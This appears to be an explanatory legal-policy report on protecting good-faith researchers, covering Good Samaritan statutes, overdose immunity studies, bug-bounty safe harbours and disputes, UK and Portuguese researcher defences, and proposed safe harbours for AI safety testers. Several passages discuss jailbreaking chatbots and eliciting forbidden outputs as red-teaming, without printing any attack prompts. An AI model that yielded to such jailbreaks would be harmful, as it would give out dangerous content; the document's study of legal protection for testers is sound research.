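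The immunity covers only "civil damages", so it does not stop a prosecutor from bringing criminal charges. The section also leaves existing legal duties unchanged and creates no duty to rescue.

Finally, the helper must act "not for compensation". A paid ambulance company can buy insurance and include the premium in its price, but a passer-by cannot, so it makes some sense to reserve the immunity for unpaid helpers.

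### Whether repaying expenses forfeits protection

The section does not define "compensation". Suppose the driver uses $40 worth of bandages and blankets on the injured passenger, and the passenger's family later repays the $40. If that counts as compensation, the driver could lose the immunity despite making no profit.

The section probably lets the driver keep immunity. Helping "for compensation" most naturally means helping in exchange for pay, and the driver neither bargained for money nor ended up better off. The legislature also wrote in the section that it wanted to encourage people to volunteer, and losing immunity over $40 would discourage them. The section's wording is looser than that of the neighbouring *Health and Safety Code section 1799.100*, under which businesses and non-profits on a state registry must donate their goods or services "without expectation and receipt of compensation".

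But there is a respectable argument that reimbursement counts as compensation under California's statute. The majority in *Van Horn* reasoned that because legislators had defined a term broadly in one section, they must have meant something narrower where they did not. A court using the same method could point out that Congress expressly excluded reimbursement from compensation in 1997, and that California's legislators did not copy the exception in 2009. A helper who agrees on repayment beforehand takes more risk than one who accepts it afterwards. A doctor who bills the patient, as the surgeons in *Cotnam v. Wisdom* billed the patient's estate, would have great difficulty claiming to be unpaid.

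Congress made an exception for expenses in the *Volunteer Protection Act of 1997*, a federal statute for people who volunteer for non-profit organisations or government bodies. The Act defines a volunteer as someone who receives no compensation "other than reasonable reimbursement or allowance for expenses actually incurred", and no more than $500 a year in other things of value in place of compensation.

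Suppose a non-profit that audits AI systems recruits the hypothetical tester from earlier sections. The tester remains a volunteer if the non-profit repays the $1,200 in usage fees, but loses that status if it also pays $20 an hour for the 60 hours of work. A $1,200 laptop given as thanks would probably also end the tester's volunteer status, because it exceeds the $500 limit and repays no expense.

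The Act protects volunteers from liability for harm they cause while acting within their responsibilities for the organisation, whether or not there is an emergency, provided they hold any licence or authorisation the work requires. As in California, the protection excludes gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It also excludes criminal or reckless misconduct, harm from driving a car, and anything a volunteer does while under the influence of alcohol or drugs. The organisation remains liable for the harm, so an injured person may still be able to sue it.

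California's section protects a stranger who happens to be at the scene, while the federal Act protects a volunteer with an agreed role. An agreed role makes reimbursement easier to arrange, because the organisation can set a budget before the volunteer starts and check receipts.

### Whether immunity changes what people do

Congress declared in the 1997 Act that potential liability deters volunteers, but the Act itself gives no figures. Bonta and Binsacca report being told that medical professionals sometimes refuse to volunteer for homeless people because they worry about liability and insurance. Both statements are plausible, but neither measures how much help the law prevents.

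The law professor David Hyman tried to count rescues and failures to rescue in *Rescue Without Law* (2006). According to the University of Illinois' *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows*, Hyman compared reports of non-rescues from the media and other sources with records from the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about 20 other organisations that give awards for rescues. He found an average of 1.7 non-rescues a year in the United States, against 263 rescues in which people risked their own safety and 1,003 less dangerous ones, or about 740 rescues for every non-rescue. About 100 people a year died trying to save someone else.

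Both counts are surely too low. Many rescuers never receive an award, and people who walk past an accident rarely appear in the news, so the true ratio could be very different. Hyman was mainly arguing against making rescue compulsory, which only three states had done. His figures suggest that many people help without any legal duty, sometimes at great risk. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of immunity, because he did not compare similar places with and without it, and some of the rescuers he counted already had statutory protection.

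Better evidence comes from overdose Good Samaritan laws, which American states adopted in large numbers after 2010. Unlike section 1799.102, these laws give a person who calls 911 for a friend who has overdosed limited protection from criminal consequences, usually for minor offences such as drug possession. Some laws prevent an arrest, while others allow the arrest but prevent a charge or prosecution, or only provide for a lighter sentence.

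*Good Samaritan Laws and Overdose Mortality in the United States* (Hamilton, Davis and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this difference matters. The researchers used death records from more than 3,100 counties for 2013 to 2018, when fentanyl was spreading, and compared death rates before and after each state adopted its law. They adjusted for national trends, local demographics, several other drug policies and the fact that neighbouring counties tend to have similar death rates. They also accounted for laws that make it easier to get naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, because many states passed these at about the same time as their Good Samaritan laws.

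In states that combined protection from arrest with a naloxone law, overdose deaths did not fall in the year of adoption. They were 3% lower a year later and 7% lower (95% range 3% to 11%) after two years. Deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids were 11% lower after two years. States whose laws gave weaker protection had no significant reduction.

The delay makes sense if people need time to hear about a law and trust it. But states chose when to legislate, and the study could not rule out other changes that happened at the same time. A significant result for one group of laws but not another also does not prove that their effects differed. Places with any Good Samaritan law but no naloxone law had 16% fewer deaths, which fits the explanation poorly. Hamilton and colleagues advise caution about that figure, which is based on only 2% of their observations.

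Earlier studies disagree on whether Good Samaritan laws reduce overdose deaths. McClellan and colleagues (2018, abstract reproduced by Drug Policy Facts) found 15% fewer opioid-overdose deaths in states with these laws, a result at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). They found no significant difference between stronger and weaker laws, but their data ended in 2014, when few states protected callers from arrest. Rees and colleagues (2017, summarised by the Cato Institute) compared changes within states from 1999 to 2014. They linked naloxone laws to 9 to 11% fewer opioid deaths but found no significant effect of Good Samaritan laws. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Atkins, Durrance and Kim (2019) extended the period to 2016 and also found no significant effect. Hamilton and colleagues add that neither the Rees nor the Atkins study separated laws by strength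 or allowed for a delay in their effect.

If the laws save lives by encouraging calls, people should call 911 more often. *Lay responder naloxone access and Good Samaritan law compliance* (Watson, Ray and colleagues, 2018), an Indiana survey, found that people who knew about the law were more likely to have called at the last overdose they witnessed. Only 75 people answered the relevant questions, and those who call may simply be more likely to learn about the law. *Intention to seek emergency medical services during community overdose events*, a survey in British Columbia, found that 89.6% of respondents intended to call in future.

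People don't always act on their intentions, though. *Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration*, a study of a Pittsburgh overdose-prevention programme, found that someone called 911 in only 16% of the overdoses participants reported. The share rose briefly after Pennsylvania's law took effect and later fell below 6%. The researchers mention several possible reasons, including continuing fear of arrest, cost, stigma and the belief that someone revived with naloxone needs no further care. People with naloxone have less need of an ambulance, so the programme's figures may understate the law's effect elsewhere.

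Legal protection also has to be reliable. Ohio allows a person to use the immunity in its Good Samaritan law only twice, and excludes anyone on probation or parole, according to *It's a last straw situation*, a study of rural drug users. *When people who use drugs can't differentiate between medical care and cops* reports that participants in a North Carolina syringe programme knew about their state's law but avoided calling 911 because, they said, local police routinely arrested people at overdose scenes anyway.

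Opponents worry that immunity will encourage the conduct it protects. Maine's governor Paul LePage vetoed naloxone and Good Samaritan bills, arguing that they would encourage drug use and hamper the police. McClellan and colleagues found no significant link between such laws and non-medical opioid use. North Dakota State University's *Good Samaritan Laws May Save Lives and Reduce Drug Crime* summarises a 2026 study by Raymond March, who found significant reductions in four of five categories of drug sales after states adopted the laws. At least some of his results count arrests, which could fall because dealers sell less or because police arrest fewer people, but neither study supports LePage's prediction.

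Overall, the evidence suggests that strong protection has a modest benefit when people know about it and trust it. The evidence is weaker for laws that still allow the caller to be arrested.

### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

A person who tests AI systems and a driver who stops to help at a crash both risk being sued for trying to help others. Even a small chance of a ruinous claim may deter them, particularly if they gain little from helping. A promise of immunity could therefore lead to more testing and more reports, although we cannot estimate how many more from the overdose studies.

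But section 1799.102 would do almost nothing for the hypothetical tester, because it excuses ordinary carelessness and the tester broke the terms of service on purpose. Van Horn sued over how Torti moved her, whereas a developer could sue over the jailbreak attempt itself, even if the tester worked with great care and harmed nobody.

Testing an AI system also seldom meets section 1799.102's requirement of a "scene of an emergency", because it seldom involves anyone who needs immediate medical attention. California's governor can declare an emergency over cyberterrorism, but on Bonta and Binsacca's reading, that would not by itself create such a scene. A state immunity also cannot override a federal claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

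The Volunteer Protection Act does not require an emergency, but it has other limits. A tester who volunteers for a non-profit auditor might invoke it if the testing accidentally disrupted a developer's service. The developer would answer that deliberately breaching its terms was wilful misconduct, which the Act does not protect. The Act does not cover someone who volunteers directly for a for-profit company. If the developer is a non-profit, section 4(b) preserves its right to sue its own volunteers.

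Overdose laws are a closer match, because the caller, like a tester who reports a jailbreak, has to admit to breaking the rules. A company that promises not to sue but still suspends accounts resembles a state that rules out prosecution but allows arrest, since both immediately penalize the person for coming forward. Hamilton and colleagues' results give some reason to think that such a promise would achieve less than one that also covered suspension. But the comparison is loose, because losing an account is much less frightening than being arrested, and a tester usually has time to get advice before reporting.

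To protect AI testers, a legislature would have to cover the access itself, drop the requirement of an emergency, and decide whether testers must be unpaid. Under a definition like the one in the Volunteer Protection Act, a funder could reimburse the tester's $1,200 in expenses without removing the immunity, but the tester would lose it by accepting a developer's $10,000 reward, even for reporting the same flaw after equally careful testing.

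## Safe harbours for software security researchers

Software companies can give outside testers permission to access their systems, which Good Samaritan statutes do not. Many companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how outsiders should report security flaws, and some also run a bug bounty. A safe harbour is usually a short passage in the policy or the bounty's terms. Much of anti-hacking law depends on what a computer's owner allows, so the owner can use a safe harbour to improve a researcher's legal position without new legislation.

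### How advance permission works

Suppose a researcher notices that changing one digit in a shop's web address brings up another customer's invoice. Opening that invoice without permission could violate the CFAA, because other people's records are off-limits. If the shop has already authorised tests of its website, the access is neither "without authorization" nor beyond what the shop allowed, so a civil claim would lack a necessary element. A prosecutor would face the same problem, because the crime also requires a lack of authorisation.

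Permission has a similar effect on the other two risks. The shop can waive the parts of its terms of service that forbid testing. Section 1201 defines circumvention as bypassing a technical lock without the copyright owner's authority, so a company that owns the software can give that authority. *Safe Harbor*, a model clause from the disclose.io project, covers anti-hacking law, anti-circumvention law and terms of service in separate sentences. The software-hosting company GitHub goes further in its policy by naming the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and promising not to notify law enforcement about accidental or good-faith violations.

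Such clauses used to be rare. In *#legalbugbounty*, a project to standardise the legal terms of bug bounties, Elazari called safe harbour "the exception, not the standard". HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, published a standard clause in November 2022. According to HackerOne (2022), many programmes already had a safe harbour by then, and the clause was meant to give them one short text that researchers could easily understand. New programmes on HackerOne's platform now include the clause unless the organisation opts out.

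### The Gold Standard Safe Harbor clause by clause

An organisation that adopts HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* makes the statement's promises in its own name, so "we" in the text means the organisation, not HackerOne.

The statement defines good-faith security research as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. A researcher who also copies customer records to sell them would fall outside this definition. Researchers must work in a manner "designed to avoid any harm" to individuals or the public. Under that wording, precautions seem to matter as well as the outcome, so someone who tested carefully but still crashed a server could qualify. Researchers must also use the information "primarily" to make the product or its users safer, which allows secondary motives such as reputation or a reward.

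The statement does not mention extortion, but HackerOne explains in its guidance that research done for extortion is not in good faith. Asking whether a company pays for reports is clearly acceptable, but threatening to publish a flaw unless the company pays is not. Disputes are more likely when a researcher sets a publication date and asks about payment in the same email, because the company may read the date as a threat.

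Next, the organisation declares good-faith research authorised and promises not to take adversarial legal action over it. It also waives any conflicting restriction in its terms of service or acceptable use policy. But it does not expressly promise to keep the researcher's account open. A researcher could argue that the organisation should not suspend them for breaking a rule it has waived, though a separate technical safe harbour would settle the question.

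These protections apply only while the programme is active and the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow its guidelines. The effort need not be perfect, so someone who misreads an ambiguous list of permitted websites may still be protected, but someone who ignores a clear exclusion probably is not.

The organisation then promises not to sue or report the researcher, including for bypassing technical measures that protect the applications in scope, which covers the section 1201 risk. If somebody else takes legal action, the organisation will "take steps to make known" that the research was in good faith. A letter to that effect could be useful evidence, but the organisation does not offer to pay for a lawyer.

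Researchers should ask the organisation before doing anything that the guidelines do not cover or that might not count as good faith. The statement ends with a warning that the organisation cannot authorise tests of third-party infrastructure. For example, if a shop rents its servers from a cloud provider, the shop's permission would not cover the provider's own systems.

HackerOne's guidance adds some principles missing from the statement. Protection should apply by default, because a researcher who accepts terms only when submitting a report has already done the testing. The organisation should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it must not withdraw protection retroactively. These rules are sensible, but HackerOne names no arbitrator. If the two sides cannot agree, it tells them to look to common best practice, which will not help much if they also disagree about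 what that is.

HackerOne can at least remove an organisation from its platform. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) describes how it removed Voatz, the maker of a mobile voting app, in 2020. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reported flaws in the app, and Voatz had denied them and removed its legal protections for independent researchers. Some of those involved said Voatz had also reported a researcher to the FBI.

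The definition refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability", and it is doubtful that every jailbreak qualifies. This helps explain why HackerOne introduced a separate framework for AI research in January 2026.

### The Justice Department's policy and the copyright exemption

The US government has also reduced the legal risk for researchers who work without a company's permission. In May 2022, the Department of Justice for the first time directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases* (Marañon, 2022) reports that the policy applies to all federal prosecutors, who must consult the department's computer-crime section before they bring charges. HackerOne's definition of good-faith security research, published six months after the policy, is nearly identical to the department's.

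The Justice Department's policy change may have been smaller than it looked. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said the department had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith security research, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* found it unclear how much the department's approach to cases would change. Still, having the policy in writing is more useful to researchers who worry about prosecution.

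The exemption from section 1201 has a firmer legal basis, because it is a regulation that courts apply. The Librarian of Congress first granted it in 2015 and has renewed it every three years, most recently in 2024. It lets people bypass the locks on software solely for good-faith security research, either on a device they acquired lawfully or on a computer or network whose owner or operator has authorised the work. The owner of an internet-connected door lock can therefore decrypt its software to look for flaws, even if the manufacturer objects.

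The exemption offers much less to testers of closed AI models. These models run on the developer's servers, so testers would need the developer's authorisation, and those who have it have little need for the exemption. The exemption also does not allow anyone to distribute tools for bypassing locks.

Neither measure gives complete protection, even in ordinary software research. The charging policy does not affect private lawsuits or bind state prosecutors, who can use their own states' computer-crime laws. The department can also change it without Congress. The exemption defeats a private claim under section 1201, but the regulation expressly provides no defence to claims under other laws, including the CFAA. A company could still sue for breach of contract, and another company whose systems the researcher touched could bring its own claims. Foreign authorities could also apply their own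 law, so neither American measure helps a researcher in Manchester who tests a British company's server.

### DJI and Kevin Finisterre

The Chinese drone maker DJI launched a bug bounty in late August 2017, offering $100 to $30,000, but did not specify which of its systems researchers could test. Kevin Finisterre, an American drone security researcher, found that DJI had accidentally published encryption keys in source code on GitHub. He also found keys to cloud storage containing flight logs and customers' passports and driving licences. SecurityWeek's *Drone Maker DJI, Researcher Quarrel Over Bug Bounty Program* quotes him as saying he searched the data for military and government addresses to judge how serious the exposure was.

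Finisterre asked DJI about the programme's rules. According to Gizmodo, he said that DJI had confirmed that the programme covered its servers, and that the two sides had exchanged about 130 emails. DJI told him he qualified for the full $30,000 but would have to sign an agreement to receive it. He objected that the agreement gave researchers no real protection, restricted his freedom of speech and put his right to work at risk.

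While Finisterre was negotiating with a DJI representative in the United States, the company's legal department in China sent him a letter raising the possibility of CFAA charges. According to DroneDJ's *Security researcher exposes DJI customer data, walks away from $30k bug bounty*, Finisterre wrote that four lawyers had told him the agreement was very risky, and that getting it into a form he could sign would cost several thousand dollars. He gave up the reward and published an 18-page account.

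DJI gave a different account in a statement that The Next Web (2017) reproduced. It acknowledged sending a draft legal letter about Finisterre's unauthorised use of data from its server, but said that it had continued to negotiate in good faith and that he had refused terms the two sides had set out together. It also accused him of making threats if it did not meet his terms. Some security researchers blamed DJI for the unclear scope, while others thought that Finisterre should not have accessed the data and that the agreement was reasonable.

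Even by DJI's account, the company left the legal terms until after the research. By then Finisterre had accessed the servers, and DJI could decide both whether to pay him and whether to pursue him. A clause like HackerOne's, in force from the start, would have made DJI's threat over the server access much weaker. It might not have ended the dispute, because DJI could still have said that he looked at more customer data than he needed to prove the flaw.

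Repaying Finisterre's legal fees might have allowed him to keep negotiating, but would not have removed the restrictions on what he could say. He turned down the $30,000 rather than accept them. DJI later clarified the programme's scope but reserved the right to decide "in its sole discretion" when and how to make reported flaws public.

### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

In a later dispute, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published flaws in Microsoft products without waiting for fixes. The posts began in April 2026 on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and included working code to exploit the flaws. By late May there were six: BlueHammer, RedSun, UnDefend, YellowKey, GreenPlasma and MiniPlasma. Most let an attacker who is already on a computer gain greater control of it. YellowKey gets around BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, and UnDefend disrupts Microsoft's antivirus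 software. The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases never justifiable as researcher threatens more* reports that attackers used BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend in real intrusions.

Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) denies that the company received the details before publication, but Simpson reports that the researcher claimed to have sent Microsoft both the flaws and the code. The researcher also accused Microsoft of ignoring messages, failing to pay for reports and deleting the account used to submit them. A spokesperson told CPO Magazine that Microsoft does not remove such accounts and could not confirm which account the researcher meant. Microsoft did ban the researcher's GitHub account on 23 May.

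Four days later, Microsoft wrote that releasing working code for unpatched flaws was "never justifiable". In the same paragraph, it said that its Digital Crimes Unit would continue to bring cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many researchers took this as a threat. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems said both sides might have been unreasonable, but that the world's largest software vendor had to be "the adult in the room".

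On 1 June, Microsoft said it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing security research, but would work with law enforcement when someone broke the law and maliciously caused real harm to customers. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* reports that Nightmare Eclipse responded by suggesting that the company had already taken legal action.

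A standard safe harbour would probably not have protected these releases. Programme guidelines normally require coordinated disclosure, and publishing attack code before a fix is hard to reconcile with a duty to avoid harm. The risk fell on Microsoft's customers, who had done nothing to provoke the dispute. But a researcher who feels mistreated by a vendor has few options if that vendor is the only place to report a flaw.

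Anyone can look for flaws in Windows on their own computer without entering Microsoft's systems, so the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not easily apply to the research itself. The dispute was mainly about publishing the findings. Testers of closed AI models face more legal risk because every test runs on the developer's servers.

Simpson, a former federal prosecutor, argues that talk of criminal enforcement discourages researchers from reporting at all. He cites a survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in which 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor. But 92% had used some form of coordinated disclosure. Most did not expect money, while 70% expected regular updates. The survey dates from 2016 and records what people said they might do, so it cannot show how many reports legal threats prevent.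 It suggests that many researchers care less about payment than about a reply, which costs the company little.

### Britain's promised defence

The Computer Misuse Act treats access as unauthorised only if the person lacks consent from someone entitled to control that access. A company's advance permission therefore works in Britain much as it does in the United States. A new statutory defence would matter most to researchers without such permission.

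UK ministers have considered a legal defence for security researchers for years. In January 2025, the science minister Patrick Vallance rejected a proposed amendment because it might create a loophole for criminals. On 3 December 2025, the security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", if they met certain safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pledges to rewrite Computer Misuse Act* (2025). In a committee debate in February 2026, reported by TheyWorkForYou, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan said a workable defence would have to apply across the whole economy, but he also called the Home Office's proposal a "limited defence" to the offence of unauthorised access.

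Soon after the government announced its National Security Bill in May 2026, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported details from people briefed on the plans. The defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop when they found a vulnerability. If a scan showed that a hospital's server was running an outdated program, for example, the researcher could not check whether an attacker could get in, although many organisations want such proof before they act.

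Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify for the defence. Officials reportedly estimate that about 300 people are accredited, or 0.4% of the industry's nearly 70,000 workers. Accredited testers would also have to do the tests personally, which could stop them from supervising junior staff and leaves it unclear whether they could use AI tools. The cyber policy consultant Jen Ellis said this would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The government reportedly feared that a broader defence would give malicious hackers legal cover. That concern is reasonable, but accreditation is a crude way to address it, because it excludes careful hobbyists and is little evidence of how an accredited person acted in a particular case.

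The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal. On 9 December 2026, the government launched a National Cyber Action Plan and again promised to introduce a statutory defence. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026) says the defence would let "cyber security companies" test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution, a phrase that leaves out people working alone. Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reports that the plan does not specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) notes that the National Security Bill had still not appeared as of 9 December. Researchers in Britain therefore have no new protection yet, and it is unclear whether the narrow version from May will survive.

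The May proposal would not help the hypothetical AI tester, because trying thousands of prompts on a chatbot is not scanning and a hobbyist would be unlikely to have the accreditation.

### Portugal's 2025 law

Portugal passed a broader exemption the day after Jarvis made his promise. Decree-Law 125/2025, which also implements the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, added an article to the country's cybercrime law. Under certain conditions, the article exempts security research from punishment for illegal access and illegal interception of data.

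To qualify for Portugal's exemption, researchers must intend to find vulnerabilities and improve security by reporting them, and must do no more than is necessary to detect them. They must promptly tell the system's owner and Portugal's National Cybersecurity Centre. The exemption does not cover methods such as flooding a service with traffic, phishing, stealing passwords or installing malware. Researchers must keep any data confidential and delete it within ten days of the fix.

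Portugal therefore sets conditions on what researchers do but, unlike the British draft, not on who they are. A student in Lisbon with no professional qualification can use the exemption and can go beyond a simple scan. The duty to inform a public authority also helps, because the report then reaches someone besides the company, which may prefer to ignore it. But the exemption covers only criminal punishment, so a company could still sue for breach of contract or close the researcher's account.

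To rely on the public-interest exemption, a researcher must also not seek any economic advantage from the work beyond their normal professional pay. Someone who breaks into a system without permission in the hope of a $10,000 reward would have trouble meeting that condition. Reimbursement of $1,200 in actual costs is easier to defend because it leaves the researcher no better off, although the article does not mention reimbursement. Research with the owner's consent is exempt on a separate ground, so ordinary bug bounties can continue.

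### Permission does not create a right to payment

Under *negotiorum gestio*, someone who helps another without asking may later claim expenses. A company that publishes a safe harbour agrees to testing in advance. This removes one of the main obstacles to a tester's claim in German law, which is that the testing went against the company's wishes.

The claim for expenses would still be weak. A company that invites tests without offering money has indicated fairly clearly that it wants unpaid help, and a researcher who accepts those terms can hardly bill the company afterwards. HackerOne's statement does not promise to repay costs.

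Any payment has to come from a contract or a similar binding promise. A bug bounty is a public offer, which in English and American law can become a contract when someone does what it asks. Section 657 of the German Civil Code makes a publicly announced reward binding even if the person who earned it was not acting for the reward. Whether a researcher has earned the reward depends on the exact conditions announced. If DJI's original announcement did not mention a confidentiality agreement, Finisterre could have argued that he had already earned the $30,000 and that DJI could not add a condition later. That argument would have been stronger than a claim in restitution, but he would have needed money to sue.

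## The 2024 proposal to protect AI testers and the rules written since

HackerOne's standard safe harbour covers research on security flaws, which leaves out many of the problems AI testers look for. For example, a chatbot may explain how to make a poison without anyone stealing a password or entering a closed part of the system. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader version for AI, asking developers for both a legal and a technical safe harbour. The 23 authors included specialists in machine learning, security and law, as well as Southen, the artist who had lost his Midjourney accounts. Eight of them also released an open letter through the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, and invited other researchers to sign it.

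### What seven developers allowed in early 2024

The 2024 proposal compared the published policies for seven AI systems: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2, Inflection-1, Meta's Llama 2, Midjourney v6 and Cohere's models. The comparison covered what access outsiders could get, whether the developer ran a bug bounty or a programme for researchers, whether it offered a legal safe harbour, and how it treated users it accused of breaking the rules.

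The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited common kinds of safety testing, such as jailbreaking. Where a developer offered a safe harbour, it usually covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to an account. Such a safe harbour might protect a tester who found a way to read other customers' chats, but would not protect one who got the chatbot to produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, so even a careful security researcher could not be sure of protection.

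OpenAI and Cohere went further. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute post, Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if the tester disclosed flaws properly, though it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". So the proposal changed at least one company's policy, but the new wording left some doubt about who qualified, since a hobbyist testing a model at home might not count as academic.

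Testers also had little idea what would happen if a developer objected to their work. Only Google and Inflection gave users a reason when enforcing rules against them, and the 2024 proposal identified an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic, Meta and Cohere apparently offered suspended users neither a reason nor an appeal.

Researchers could avoid breaking the terms by applying to a developer's official access programme, if it had one. But these programmes often did not tell applicants they had been rejected, and the 2024 proposal reports its authors' strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. People without such contacts had to choose between waiting for an answer that might never come and testing without permission.

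### Suspended accounts and their effect on research

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many people lost accounts or whether the companies had other reasons for the suspensions.

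Southen's case is the exception. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", meaning it produced images very close to existing works. Midjourney did not warn him of the suspensions or explain them, and the paper does not itemise what they cost him.

In its terms, Midjourney also threatened users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The authors saw this as a way to deter research into copying. The clause is aimed at infringement, but it could reasonably worry a tester who deliberately reproduces a still from a film to document the problem.

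The 2024 proposal cites few examples of legal action, and those come from ordinary security research or from a dispute between companies. In that dispute, The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI sought dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The allegation showed that a developer might describe unwelcome prompting as hacking, although defending against a large publisher's lawsuit is very different from deciding whether to sue a volunteer tester.

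Most outside testing concentrated on models from Meta and OpenAI. Researchers could download Meta's Llama models and test them on their own computers, where Meta could not cut off their access. OpenAI's models were popular and available through an API, and OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. This is a poor way to decide which systems get examined, because a developer that enforces strict terms may receive less scrutiny than one that tolerates testing.

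Colleagues told the authors that some researchers waited for others to go first and copied whatever had not led to a ban. Others chose milder subjects, such as text, when testing images or a model's use of tools might have revealed more serious problems. Some shared their findings only with close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish, so a developer or the public may learn of a flaw late or not at all.

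These conversations were informal, and the authors acknowledge that they missed people who had given up on testing. The evidence shows that some researchers changed their work because they feared the developers' rules, but not how common this was or how many flaws went unreported as a result.

### The promises developers would make

The model wording for the legal safe harbour makes much the same promises as HackerOne's statement. The main difference is that it covers research into any flaw in the system and any output that the usage policy forbids, so a tester would not have to argue that a jailbreak is a security vulnerability. The paper describes its proposal as "indemnifying" safety research, a word that usually means covering someone's losses, but the model wording does not promise to pay a tester's legal bills.

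A company also cannot waive criminal law. In certain places, producing some kinds of content is illegal even for a tester with honest motives, and this is a particular risk with image and video generators. The proposal therefore called on governments to publish guidelines and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours. It presented a standard safe harbour as a possible complement to the work on AI testing that President Biden's 2023 executive order had assigned to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

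Under the technical safe harbour, a developer would promise to "make all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith researchers' accounts. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt it. It would offer a research access programme with independent and timely review, allow appeals against suspensions, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly penalised.

The phrase "reasonable efforts" gives the developer some leeway. An automated system might close a tester's account after a few hundred suspicious prompts, and the developer could still say it had made reasonable efforts to avoid this. The promise to reinstate the account would then matter more to the tester than the promise not to suspend it.

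In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the developer had listed, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting services, destroying data or harming other users' experience. If they came across someone else's private data, they would have to stop, report it immediately and delete their copies. They would also have to keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, or longer if publishing them would break the law.

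If both developers in the hypothetical case had adopted the proposal, the tester who found the universal jailbreak would report it to each of them, wait the usual 90 days and then publish. The tester would have good protection against a lawsuit and a right to appeal against a suspension, but would still not be reimbursed for the $1,200 they spent.

### Misusers who claim to be researchers

Anyone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be doing research, and their prompts may look exactly like an honest tester's. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what people do rather than who they are, an idea they take from an earlier proposal by Abdo and colleagues to protect research on social media. A tester who faced a legal claim would have to show, in court if necessary, that they had followed the rules. Someone who sold a jailbreak, ignored the duty to report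 it or broke the law would have no protection, so the safe harbour would not make misuse less risky for them.

This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can examine the dates of reports and what the tester did with the output, and a developer can always sue later. Account suspensions are harder, because a developer closes an account to stop harm before it happens and cannot wait for a court. Searching for a jailbreak may also take weeks, during which even an honest tester has nothing to report.

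The proposal suggests two solutions to this difficulty. One is for independent bodies, such as universities, government agencies and non-profits, to vet researchers in advance. Each body would have its own API keys, authorise its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as such an intermediary for researchers using Meta's social media data. The proposal suggests starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme through which AI developers and non-profits share resources with researchers.

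Vetting also has drawbacks. According to the 2024 proposal, a company might work with only a few vetting bodies, or leave out the more critical ones. A university that is responsible for every misused key also has good reason to turn away strangers without research jobs, including hobbyists who test at weekends.

The other solution is a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts. The developer would publish its criteria and decisions, and ideally independent reviewers would decide the appeals. This keeps testing open to people who don't belong to an institution, although they lose access while they wait for a decision. A developer could reasonably offer advance approval to researchers who plan dangerous tests and appeals to everyone else.

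In either case, the authors consider it essential that the company not be the only judge of who acted in good faith. A developer whose model has just failed a test has an incentive to find fault with the tester. But the template wording does not name an outside body to settle disputes, so a company could adopt it in full and still decide appeals itself.

### The petition for a copyright exemption

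A separate attempt to protect testers used copyright law. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned the U.S. Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 so that researchers could investigate bias in generative AI. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office denied the request in the review of exemptions it holds every three years.

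Several supporters of outside testing spoke at a U.S. Copyright Office hearing in April 2024. They included Longpre, Elazari of the bug bounty project, and Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for better legal protection for security research (transcript, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024). The opponents included AACS, the organisation behind the copy protection on Blu-ray discs.

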